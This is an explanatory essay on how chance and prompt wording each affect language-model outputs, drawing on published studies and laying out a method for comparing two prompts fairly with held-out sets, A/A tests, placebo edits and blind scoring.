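All these figures come from models that were current in December 2023. The split between model and prompt could be quite different for a newer image generator. People's reactions to a lucky picture have probably changed less, but that is a guess.

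### When one result is a good guide

People can learn a lot about a prompt from a single output when that output is a computer program. In *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked 80 students who had taken one semester of programming to describe simple programming problems in English. Codex turned each description into a program, and a website tested the program and showed the student which tests had failed. The researchers later generated 200 programs from each student prompt with each of five other models.

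With one of these models, StarCoderBase, prompts that had worked on a student's first attempt succeeded 65% of the time on average, while those that had failed succeeded 8% of the time. The students' prompts differed so much in quality that one run was usually enough to tell the good ones from the bad. A single success was strong evidence that a prompt was good because most bad prompts hardly ever worked.

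Prompts that worked only after earlier failures were less reliable, at 52%. The same drop appeared with four of the five models, though not with GPT-3.5. This could be because some students kept trying until they got lucky. But problems that take several attempts are also likely to be harder, and we can't separate the two explanations using the averages.

Babe and colleagues also counted clear cases of luck. With the smaller models, nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for a student succeeded less than 20% of the time. With the larger models, it was under 3%. Clear bad luck, where a prompt had failed for the student but succeeded more than 80% of the time, was rarer, with one case for GPT-3.5 and two for StarCoderBase. These counts leave out the prompts in between, such as one that works half the time. They also mix luck with differences between models, because none of the five models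 tested was the Codex model the students had used.

*Substance Beats Style* (2024), a later analysis of the same prompts, concludes that students failed because their prompts lacked information, and that phrasing mattered much less. If so, adding a missing rule changes the odds of success, while only rephrasing the description is little more than running the same prompt again.

### What users believe about the model

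Whether people notice luck depends partly on whether they expect it. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, 20 students at a London university thought aloud while using Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. They blamed their own prompts for bad answers and felt that rewording a question would change the answer. Yet they commonly believed that asking the same question later would get the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed.

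Someone who believes that rewording a prompt changes the answer, but repeating it doesn't, has to credit any improvement after an edit to the edit rather than to chance. A few participants, however, treated the answers as something of a lottery.

Nearly all of them had a strategy for writing prompts, and the strategies contradicted each other. Some gave as much detail as possible because they thought it would produce a more detailed answer. Others kept prompts short because they thought the model missed details in long ones. They had learned mostly by trial and error, with some tips from friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the companies that make the models. Both strategies may well work on some tasks.

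Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, had found a similar problem when they watched people without AI expertise try to design prompts. Participants tended to generalise too much from a single success or failure, and they expected the model to take instructions the way a person would. Generalising from one success can be reasonable with a colleague, who has probably understood an instruction after following it correctly once, but a model that follows an instruction once may do so 95% of the time or 40% of the time.

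Image tools make this hard to correct, because they show users little about how randomness and settings affect the result. Liu, Kwan and colleagues note in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) that trial and error can therefore leave people with a wrong idea of how a tool works. One hobbyist they interviewed, who made posters for his coffee shop, described his method as "all try and fail". In their survey of 159 artists and hobbyists, learning by experimenting alone was nearly as popular as following third-party tutorials.

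People do notice chance when its effects are easy to see. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (2024) describes a course with more than 1,000 students in which a language model graded assignments. About 150 students pointed out that the same assignment could get different grades, and that anyone could get a better grade by regenerating the evaluation often enough. One compared it to "spinning a slot machine". These students could submit the same text twice and compare the grades, but someone who rewrites a prompt after every output never sees two results from the same prompt.

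### Pigeons and lottery tickets

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported an experiment that often comes up in discussions of superstition. He gave hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals, whatever they did, and most of them developed odd habits, such as turning in circles. Skinner argued that each bird repeated what it happened to be doing when the food arrived. Later researchers questioned this, because many of the movements looked like things pigeons do anyway when they expect food.

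In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer described an "illusion of control". In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. When Langer's team later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for more than four times as much on average, although their chance of winning was the same.

Prompting resembles both cases. A good output rewards whatever the user typed just before it, and the participants who kept more of their prompt after a lucky image behaved roughly as Skinner thought his pigeons did. Users also choose every word, which might make them feel responsible for results that are partly luck. But prompts do affect outputs, as the replay shows, whereas neither the pigeons' turning nor the choice of ticket affected the result. A prompt writer who feels in control is therefore partly right, but is likely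 to overestimate how much a particular edit did. Prompt writers, unlike the pigeons, can also check an edit by removing it and seeing whether they still get good outputs.

### Prompting as an experiment

The position paper *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* objects to the view that prompting is mostly superstition. It separates prompt engineering, which looks for the best prompt for one task without asking why it works, from what it calls prompt science, which uses prompts to discover regularities in how a model behaves. Prompt science has to make claims that could turn out to be false, for example that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's accuracy on mathematics tests.

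The paper defends trial and error on the grounds that discoveries have to start somewhere. Researchers who explored an early version of GPT-4 reported a number of surprising abilities. Others then varied the prompts systematically and found that some of these abilities, though real, were narrower than they had seemed. For instance, the model could decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text with the same cipher.

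*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* also answers critics who compare prompt tuning to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. It argues that a model can't do anything without a prompt and a sampling method, so the three should be judged together, and a better result from a better prompt reflects a real ability of the whole system. That is fair if the result holds up when someone runs the prompt again, but the reply doesn't address prompts that looked better because of lucky outputs.

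The paper's strongest point against the sceptics is that an edit that looks trivial to a person can still affect a model's accuracy. In its hypothetical example, a person thinks a comma in a prompt is meaningless, but the model has learned from its training data that a correctly placed comma goes with an 80% chance of a right answer and a misplaced one with only 40%. Someone who dismisses an edit as superstition because it looks pointless is also judging it without a test.

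## How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Researchers can measure how much of the variation in results comes from the prompt and how much comes from luck by running several prompts many times each. Suppose the shop runs two prompts twice each, and a reviewer scores the summaries out of 10. The first prompt's summaries get 4 and 6, and the second's get 7 and 9.

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean of the four scores is 6.5, so their variance is (2.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 2.5²) / 4 = 3.25. The two prompts average 5 and 8, each 1.5 away from 6.5, which gives a variance of 2.25 between prompts. Every score is 1 away from its own prompt's average, which gives a variance of 1 between runs of the same prompt. The parts add up to the total:

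3.25 = 2.25 + 1

So the prompt explains 69% of the variance and repeated runs explain 31%, a split that statisticians call a variance decomposition. With only two runs per prompt, some of the 2.25 would be luck, because even two identical prompts would have slightly different averages. A serious study therefore needs far more runs.

The percentages also depend on which prompts you compare. If the second prompt had scored 5 and 7, the runs would have varied just as much, but they would have explained 80% of the variance because the two prompts' scores would have been closer together.

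### Uses for a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues decomposed the variation this way in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 language models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each one 100 times on each model. Software scored every idea for originality from 1 to 5. For each response, the researchers averaged these scores and counted the ideas.

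| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model | 11% | 34% |

Prompts mattered about as much as the choice of model for originality, but far less for the number of ideas. Prompting can therefore look powerful or almost irrelevant, depending on the measure.

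Most of the effect on originality came from three prompts that asked for it. One told the model to "be bold, be weird, be clever", another told it to avoid generic ideas, and the third told it that it was the most creative person on the planet. They averaged between 3.81 and 3.89, against 3.49 for the plain request. The remaining six, which included a paraphrase, a version full of typos and an instruction to think step by step, all averaged between 3.46 and 3.63. The variance among the averages for the plain prompt and its four minor variants was only about a seventh of the variance among all ten.

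Whether one run of each prompt is enough to compare them therefore depends on the edit. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plain prompt averaged 3.50 and the "most creative person" prompt 4.26, while repeated runs of either had a standard deviation of about 0.1 or less. A single run of each would almost always put them in the right order. The version with typos averaged 3.51, so a single run of each would rank it correctly against the plain prompt only about half the time.

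A prompt that helps one model may do little for another. The "most creative person" prompt raised Grok 4.1's score from 3.52 to 4.39, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 3.39 to 3.51.

The "most creative person" prompt cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20, even though prompts accounted for only 4% of the variation in that number. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it cut the number from 45 to 15, a change far larger than the variation between runs. Haase and colleagues conclude that their prompts had little impact on how many ideas a model generates, but the 4% is small because the models differed so much, from an average of 11 ideas for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT 5.2, and because some models also varied enormously from run to run. For someone who uses only one model, the prompt's share could be much larger, because there are no differences between models to add to the variation.

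The study covers one creative task and one object, and the scoring software tended to give longer ideas higher marks. Averaging the scores within each response also removes some of the luck, so a person who asks for a single idea will see more variation than the 11% suggests.

### What counts as a different prompt

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated how much different factors contribute to the uncertainty in models' average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across four wordings of the instructions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Most of the rest came from differences between the questions.

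Messing also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the responses to it were cut off before they gave an answer. If he had counted these as wrong, the share of variation due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. He excluded the fifth wording because he wanted to compare prompts that ask for the same thing in the same format. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of phrasing, but people writing prompts can easily leave out an instruction, and adding it back would be a real improvement.

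### Large effects on single questions

The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect on individual questions and almost none on the average. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 1* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The models answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts, at a temperature of 0.

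One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 runs per wording, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of much more than 20 points on any of the 198 questions, so these gaps are unlikely to be luck. The 20-point figure is for independent runs, however, and at temperature 0 the remaining variation may depend on how busy the server is, which may make runs sent at the same time more alike.

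Across the whole test, the difference nearly disappeared. GPT-4o got as many questions right in all 100 runs with "Please" as with "I order you". When a question needed only 51 correct runs out of 100 to count, the gap was 4 points, which could easily be chance. The only clear difference was 6.6 points, for GPT-4o mini at this lower threshold.

Both results can be true because gains on some questions offset losses on others. If a wording raises the success rate by 40 points on 20 questions and lowers it by 40 points on 20 others, the average doesn't change. Someone who tried both wordings on one of these questions, even 100 times, would correctly find that one was much better for that question, but would be wrong to expect the same on the next. Nobody knows why "Please" helped on some questions and hurt on others, so a user can't choose the right wording in advance.

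The instruction on how to format the answer had a more consistent effect. Removing it lowered the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, but made no detectable difference to the share answered correctly in at least 51 runs. Requiring a correct answer in every run makes small changes in reliability look large. A question with a 99.9% success rate has a 90% chance of being answered correctly in all 100 runs, but at 99% the chance is only 37%. At either rate, the question is almost certain to be answered correctly in at least 51 runs.

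Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that wording has large effects in newer models too. They changed test questions in ways that should not alter the answer, such as adding typos, splitting words or paraphrasing, and checked how often a model's answer to the same question switched between right and wrong. These switches made up about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models they tested, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

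However, Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of ten versions. The differences in wording may explain which five it got right, but a model that answers an unchanged question correctly half the time would also often get five out of ten. They therefore call their figures an upper bound on the effect of the wording.

Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to wording, while Messing attributes 2.7% to it. The first figure is for single answers and the second is for a model's average score, in which changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Romanou and colleagues also made rougher changes to the prompts. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful of the word-level changes, such as typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, but the most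 harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4.

### Popular techniques on repeat tests

The later Wharton reports tested popular prompting advice, and at least two of them ran each question 25 times. The second report, from June 2025, found that asking a model to think step by step had become less valuable, and could even hurt models that already reason before they answer. The third, from August 2025, tested threats and offers of a tip, and found no significant effect on overall scores.

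The fourth, from December 2025, gave six models expert roles and tested them on two sets of difficult questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports no consistent gain in accuracy, and some losses. This is compatible with the success of the "most creative person" prompt, because a role can steer a model toward a kind of idea but can't add knowledge the model lacks.

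*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025) tested several published techniques on models ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to the older Vicuna and BLOOM. It found no statistically significant difference for nearly all of the techniques. An earlier version, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), gives detailed results for six models on 750 reasoning tasks that the researchers checked by hand.

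| Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0% |
| An expert role | +1% |
| An emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | +1% |

The original study of "Let's think step by step" reported an average improvement of about 36%. The original study of emotional appeals reported a relative improvement of 115%, but Vaugrante and colleagues point out that 11 appeals were tested and the paper emphasized the results of the best one. Using the study's own figures, they calculated an average improvement of 2.6% across all 11.

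A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a technique has no effect. For one model on one set of 150 tasks, even a gain of 8.7 points was not significant. But the pooled results cover 4,500 answers per technique, enough to make an average gain of much more than 2 points unlikely. However, repeating the question in the prompt significantly helped both versions of Llama 3, but none of the other models.

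The original results may also have been right for the models of their time. By 2024, many models reasoned step by step without being told to. When GPT-4o was asked to reason this way, its answers grew from 531 to 931 characters on average, with almost no change in accuracy.

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested five prompting techniques on older and newer models, using 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its performance worse. But the newer version of Alibaba's Qwen still benefited substantially from worked examples in the prompt. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of how quickly advice can go out of date than of which techniques work today.

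Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues. In the earlier study, the clearest gains came from giving the model examples or the function's signature, which lists the inputs the function must accept. Giving the model an expert role or step-by-step instructions had no significant effect on whether the code was correct. As with the students' programming prompts, adding missing information helped more than changing the style.

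### Instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers now put instructions for a software project in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads as part of its prompt at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file. A programmer who adds a rule and then sees a task succeed can't tell from that one run whether the rule helped. Someone who rewords a chat prompt has the same problem, but repeating the test with an agent can be slower because each run may take many minutes.

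In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested these files with four agent-model combinations, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known projects whose developers had already written instruction files.

Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Neither change in the success rate was statistically significant. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.21). Judging by that p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so we can't tell from the results which individual tasks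 a file helped.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. The instruction files had a large effect on how the agents worked, but little or none on whether they succeeded. A programmer who wants the agent to use a particular tool has good reason to say so in the file.

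*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller test on newer models, with three runs per task in each condition. The agents worked without the project's context file, with the whole file in every prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could look up.

| Condition | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53% | 59% |
| Whole file | 56% | 57% |
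| Reference pages | 56% | 53% |

These figures show no sign of a benefit, but the test had only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Khatri calculates that a test of this size would detect an improvement as large as 30 points only 57% of the time.

In one task, Claude Code succeeded in two of three runs without the file, one of three with the whole file and none of three with the reference pages. With so few runs, chance alone could easily make more instructions look harmful. If the success rate had been one in three in all three conditions, the best and worst would still differ by at least two successes 38% of the time. Khatri makes no general claim from this task.

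The file may have saved time on one project. It included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt with the file and 3.7 times without it. The average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only after looking through the results, and it is based on five tasks, so it needs another test. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reports that a study by Lulla and colleagues found that instruction files reduced running time and token use, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that they increased cost.

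### Where luck has most room

In Khatri's test, most tasks either succeeded every time or failed every time, whatever the instructions. On tasks like these, neither luck nor a change to the prompt makes much difference to the result. If a prompt has success rate p, the variance of a single run, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, is

p × (1 − p)

This is also the probability of a failure followed by a success when the edit between them has no effect. It is highest at a success rate of 50% and falls towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%.

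| Success rate | Two runs of the same prompt give different results | First run fails, second succeeds after a useless edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% |

A prompt that already succeeds 99% of the time also leaves almost no room for improvement. If a prompt almost never succeeds, one success after an edit can be strong evidence that the edit helped, as with the summary in Welsh. It is usually hardest to tell whether an edit helped when the prompt's success rate is between these extremes.

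As models improve, their success rate on a given task rises through this range. One model may solve a task 5% of the time, its successor 50% and the next one 95%. The chance that a useless edit seems to work is then about 5%, 25% and 5%, respectively. On a hard task, luck can therefore become more misleading as models improve, then less so. People also start giving better models harder tasks, some of which fall in the middle of the range.

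The range also differs between models. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted in Khatri's test, six had mixed results with one agent but not the other. A programmer who switches agents may find that tasks that always succeeded now succeed only sometimes.

Models from 2026 still vary from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026) had coding agents build and repeatedly change web applications, and repeated the whole evaluation three times for each of several commercial models. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The latter two differed by only 0.001 in the main results, which is too little to show which is better. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and an overall grade hides much of what happens on individual tasks.

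Two runs of a coding agent can diverge at many points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Runs that started identically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Luck can mislead someone who edits a prompt for style even when the success rate is near 100%. Every summary the shop generates may contain the correct order number, but the writing may range from clear to clumsy.

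## Setting up a fair comparison of two prompts

Suppose the shop's starting prompt is "Summarise this complaint in one sentence", and an employee wants to add "State the order number and what the customer is asking for". To find out whether the longer prompt is better, the shop has to run both on the same complaints and set up the test so that only the prompt can explain a difference in the results. Most of this setup happens before anyone writes the new prompt.

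### Write down what counts as success

The shop starts by writing down what makes a summary good, such as being a single sentence that gives the correct order number and the customer's request. If it decides this after reading the outputs, it may adjust the standard to suit the prompt it already prefers.

The scoring rule also has to cover refusals, blank answers and outputs that break off. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had a panel of three AI agents judge whether evidence supported a claim, and counted every abstention as a mistake. With the best rewritten prompt, the panel got seven more claims right out of 120 than with the original. The panel had abstained on all seven under the original prompt, so partial credit for abstaining would have made the gain smaller.

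Choosing the analysis before seeing the data makes false positives less likely. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), language models analysed experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When they could try different adjustments for ten rounds on the same data, they found a statistically significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to choose each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%.

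Writing a complete criterion in advance is hard, though. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers refine their criteria by reading outputs, and *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how far such changes are just reactions to the particular outputs people saw. The shop can revise its criterion while working on practice cases, then freeze it before the final test. If it has to change the criterion after that, it should regrade both prompts' outputs. If a late addition happens to describe something common in the new prompt's outputs, the criterion may have been fitted to them.

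### Collect cases that resemble real use

A random sample of recent complaints is better than a set of tidy invented ones, because it includes misspellings, long digressions and customers who mention two orders. The choice of data can greatly affect the result. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) added similar, correctly labelled examples to the requests sent to Jev, a model that sorts texts into categories. This raised accuracy by 5.9 to 11.2 points on three datasets, with examples from collections that had roughly equal numbers in each category. When he took the examples from one year's consumer complaints and tested on the next year's, the gain was 0.05 points in one test and 2.6 in another. Examples helped less with long texts in general, so the more realistic data may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

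The expected answers need checking too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can find errors in clinical notes that AI software writes from recorded consultations. The study also checked 98 notes written by clinicians, which could have served as the correct answers. Every one differed from the transcript in ways that could affect care or understanding, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences per note. A model did this checking by a strict standard, so the exact numbers are debatable, but a prompt that followed the transcript faithfully would have lost marks against these notes. If both prompts keep failing the same case, the expected answer may be wrong.

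### Keep development and held-out cases apart

The shop now divides its complaints into a development set and a held-out set. Anyone may read the development set, write prompts to fix its failures and copy examples from it, but the held-out set must stay unread and play no part in choosing a wording. An edit written to fix a particular failure often fixes it, and the shop can tell whether the edit helps with other complaints only by testing it on unseen ones.

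Related cases should all go in the development set or all in the held-out set. Fox and colleagues had several notes from each consultation, all based on the same transcript, so they divided their data by consultation, not by note. Bodner removed test texts that nearly matched any text he had used for examples or development. The shop should keep all complaints about one faulty kettle together, because a prompt that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. If a held-out complaint shares whole sentences with the prompt or a development case, the held-out set has not been kept properly separate.

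GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, became known for "few-shot learning", the ability to do a new task after seeing a handful of examples in the prompt. But in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers had often used many more examples to choose the prompt, without counting them.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models on questions about 41 kinds of fact, such as where Dante was born, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each kind. With only five examples, standard selection methods picked prompts that scored 5 to 7 points lower than the prompts with the best held-out scores. For most model sizes, the selected prompts beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement.

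The prompts with the best held-out scores were probably better on average, so some of the 5 to 7 point difference was real. But finding those prompts took extra data, and part of their advantage was luck because they were selected and scored on the same data. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision, listing every prompt considered and reporting the number of evaluations on the test set, "ideally, just one".

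### Keep everything else the same

Both prompts need to run with the same model version, reasoning effort, length limit and tools. If the summaries draw on the shop's order database, both prompts should use the same saved copy. Ji's checklist also includes the dates of access, the rules for retrying failed requests and the code that extracts the answer. Retries matter because software that reruns failed outputs without reporting it gives an unreliable prompt extra chances.

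The text around the prompt can also change. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals. A change to its standing instructions between July and September lowered one of Claude Sonnet 5's scores from 99.2% to 86.6%.

Identical settings can still put one prompt at a disadvantage. Fox and colleagues tested a prompt that told a model to list the facts in a transcript and then check the clinical note for each one. The model had to rate a note with a missing fact below the complete version, and guessing would succeed half the time. With reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,024 tokens, which left little room to follow the instruction, the prompt scored 0.546. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 12,000 tokens, it scored 0.669, while another prompt gained only 0.013 from the same change. The shop should therefore test at the settings it intends to use.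 If one prompt's outputs keep getting cut off, the token limit is too low for a fair test.

### Score the starting prompt before editing

Before anyone writes a new prompt, the shop runs the starting prompt on the held-out set several times and records the total scores without anyone reading the individual outputs. The totals show how much the prompt could improve and how much the score varies between runs of the same prompt.

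Recording baseline scores early prevents people from choosing a convenient baseline later. One of the starting prompts in Fox and colleagues' study scored 0.622, 0.649 and 0.531 in three runs on the same held-out notes. The new prompt scored 0.626, which was 9.5 points above the lowest of those runs and 2.3 points below the highest. Fox and colleagues had already named the first run as the comparison, so the difference was 0.4 points. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) also runs every baseline three times to measure how much results vary before judging any change. Wanting to rerun the starting prompt only after the new one scores worse than hoped is a warning sign.

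### Alternate the two prompts

The early scores may be out of date by the time the new prompt is ready, because the model or the servers may have changed. The shop therefore runs both prompts again for the final comparison, alternating them so that a change halfway through affects both about equally. It might run the old prompt first on one complaint and the new one first on the next.

Comparing the starting prompt's early and late scores shows whether anything has shifted. Reruns in two studies found little change. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how AI agents divide their measurements between new options and old ones, reran its original prompts on the same day as a revised version, and the main measure changed by at most 1.1 points. In *HarvestBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on despite an animal 38.7% of the time in July and 39.4% with the same prompt six weeks later. If the starting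 prompt's score has moved by more than it varied between the early runs, only the alternated runs give a fair comparison.

### Score the outputs blind

Whoever wrote the new prompt will probably hope it wins, so the scorer shouldn't know which prompt produced each summary. The shop can remove the labels and shuffle the summaries. If one prompt always produces a telltale phrase, the scorer will soon recognise its summaries anyway, so an automatic check of the order number is safer than the scorer's opinion.

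A language model used as a judge has biases, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends randomising which answer appears on the left, swapping the two to see whether the verdict changes, and repeating the comparison with answers of equal length. Comparing answers of equal length is useful if length shouldn't matter, but if the shop wants short summaries, it would hide the advantage of a prompt that produces them.

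The judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at a temperature of 0, then repeated the comparison with the same answers and instructions. The total score moved by about 1 point out of 100, but the result changed between win, loss and tie on 21.2% of the prompts. Between two of the runs, 56 results moved in one model's favour and 49 in the other's, so the changes almost cancelled out. Close contests changed most often, with 43% of exact ties changing compared with about 5% of the clearest results. The shop could therefore put some trust in such a judge's total score while distrusting its verdict on any single summary.

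How often a judge repeats its verdict varies with the judge and the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a test of chat answers gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, and different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini repeat its scoring ten times and found that the uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. If the judge's variation is as large as the difference between two prompts, the shop needs more verdicts or a better judge.

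A consistent judge may still be wrong. The judges Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. They usually detected false statements in a note, but did little better than chance at detecting missing facts. Such a judge could favor the shop's new prompt because its outputs contain fewer false statements, and miss that they leave out half the order numbers. In Yorke's study, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first changed their results on only 2% to 7% of the prompts, though this was probably in part because they called far more ties. It therefore helps to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with a person's.

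### Two controls: the A/A test and the placebo edit

An A/A test compares a prompt with itself. The shop runs the starting prompt twice on each complaint, randomly labels one output A and the other B, and scores them as it would in a real comparison. Any difference in the scores must come from something other than the prompt. The shop can then shuffle the labels within each pair many times to see how large a difference chance variation between runs typically produces. If shuffling often produces a difference of 4 points, a 4-point gain from a new prompt is weak evidence of improvement.

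*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports an A/A test of this kind with a model as judge. Over 220 prompts, the average difference between two samples from the same source was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.08, so the test showed no sign of a fault. An A/A test can't reveal some biases, such as a preference for long answers, because they affect both samples equally and the expected difference is still zero. That preference would still favour a prompt that produces longer answers. A separate check in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gives a judge two identical answers. The right verdict is a tie, so any consistent preference for one position shows up.

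A/A tests can also expose unexpected faults. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes one that revealed that a company's software for online experiments wasn't dividing users in the intended proportions. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes another, in which simulated shoppers said whether they would buy a product. The researchers split 50 wordings of one message about sneakers in half and compared the two halves. Standard statistical tests too often found that the shoppers preferred one half, which showed that those statistical tests were unsuitable for that kind of data.

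A placebo edit is a change that shouldn't matter, such as a neutral sentence as long as the real addition. It helps separate the effect of an edit's content from the effect of adding any text at all. In *HarvestBench*, replacing a section of rules with a block of the same length containing no rules reduced the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on despite an animal from 38.7% to 4.8%, so prompt length couldn't explain the section's effect. For examples added to a prompt, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of the same length as a control.

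Placebos, which are edits with no useful content, can also be used to check how often a test passes changes that don't help. Bodner put 53 of them through a quick screen that set no minimum effect size, and 12 passed.

The choice of control can also affect the result. Bodner found that adding a persona to the request changed Jev's accuracy by −0.3 points, and adding a polite phrase changed it by −0.1. Compared with a neutral opening of equal length, the two together were 1.08 points better, though the interval just included zero. Perhaps any added text lowers accuracy slightly, and a persona or polite phrase offsets the loss. The comparison with the plain starting prompt matters most for the shop's decision, because the shop would otherwise use that prompt.

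If a placebo edit keeps beating the starting prompt on new cases, its effect is real, even if the edit looks pointless. The shop could then keep the placebo, but it should stop believing its explanation of why the original edit helped.

### Open the held-out set once

When the new prompt is finished, the shop runs it on the held-out set and accepts the result. Two studies from August 2026 show why the development score isn't enough. In both, a program rewrote the prompts, but people who edit by hand face the same problem. The table gives the change in score from the starting prompt.

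| Rewritten prompt | Smaller set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues: checks a note fact by fact | +5.2 points (20 consultations) | −2.3 points (47 consultations) |
| Fox and colleagues: judges the whole note | +7.3 points (20 consultations) | +0.4 points (47 consultations) |
| Ji: rewritten starting with the sceptical agent | +4.2 points (24 examples) | +5.8 points (120 examples) |
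| Ji: rewritten starting with the domain expert | +4.2 points (24 examples) | −2.5 points (120 examples) |

Both of Fox and colleagues' gains were weak to begin with, and the held-out test gave no good reason to adopt either prompt. The prompt with the 5.2-point gain ranked eight pairs of notes better and three worse, a difference that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.23). Its held-out result makes a true gain of more than about 2.7 points unlikely. For the prompt that judges the whole note, the interval runs from a loss of 12.6 points to a gain of 13.3, so that prompt might still be better or worse.

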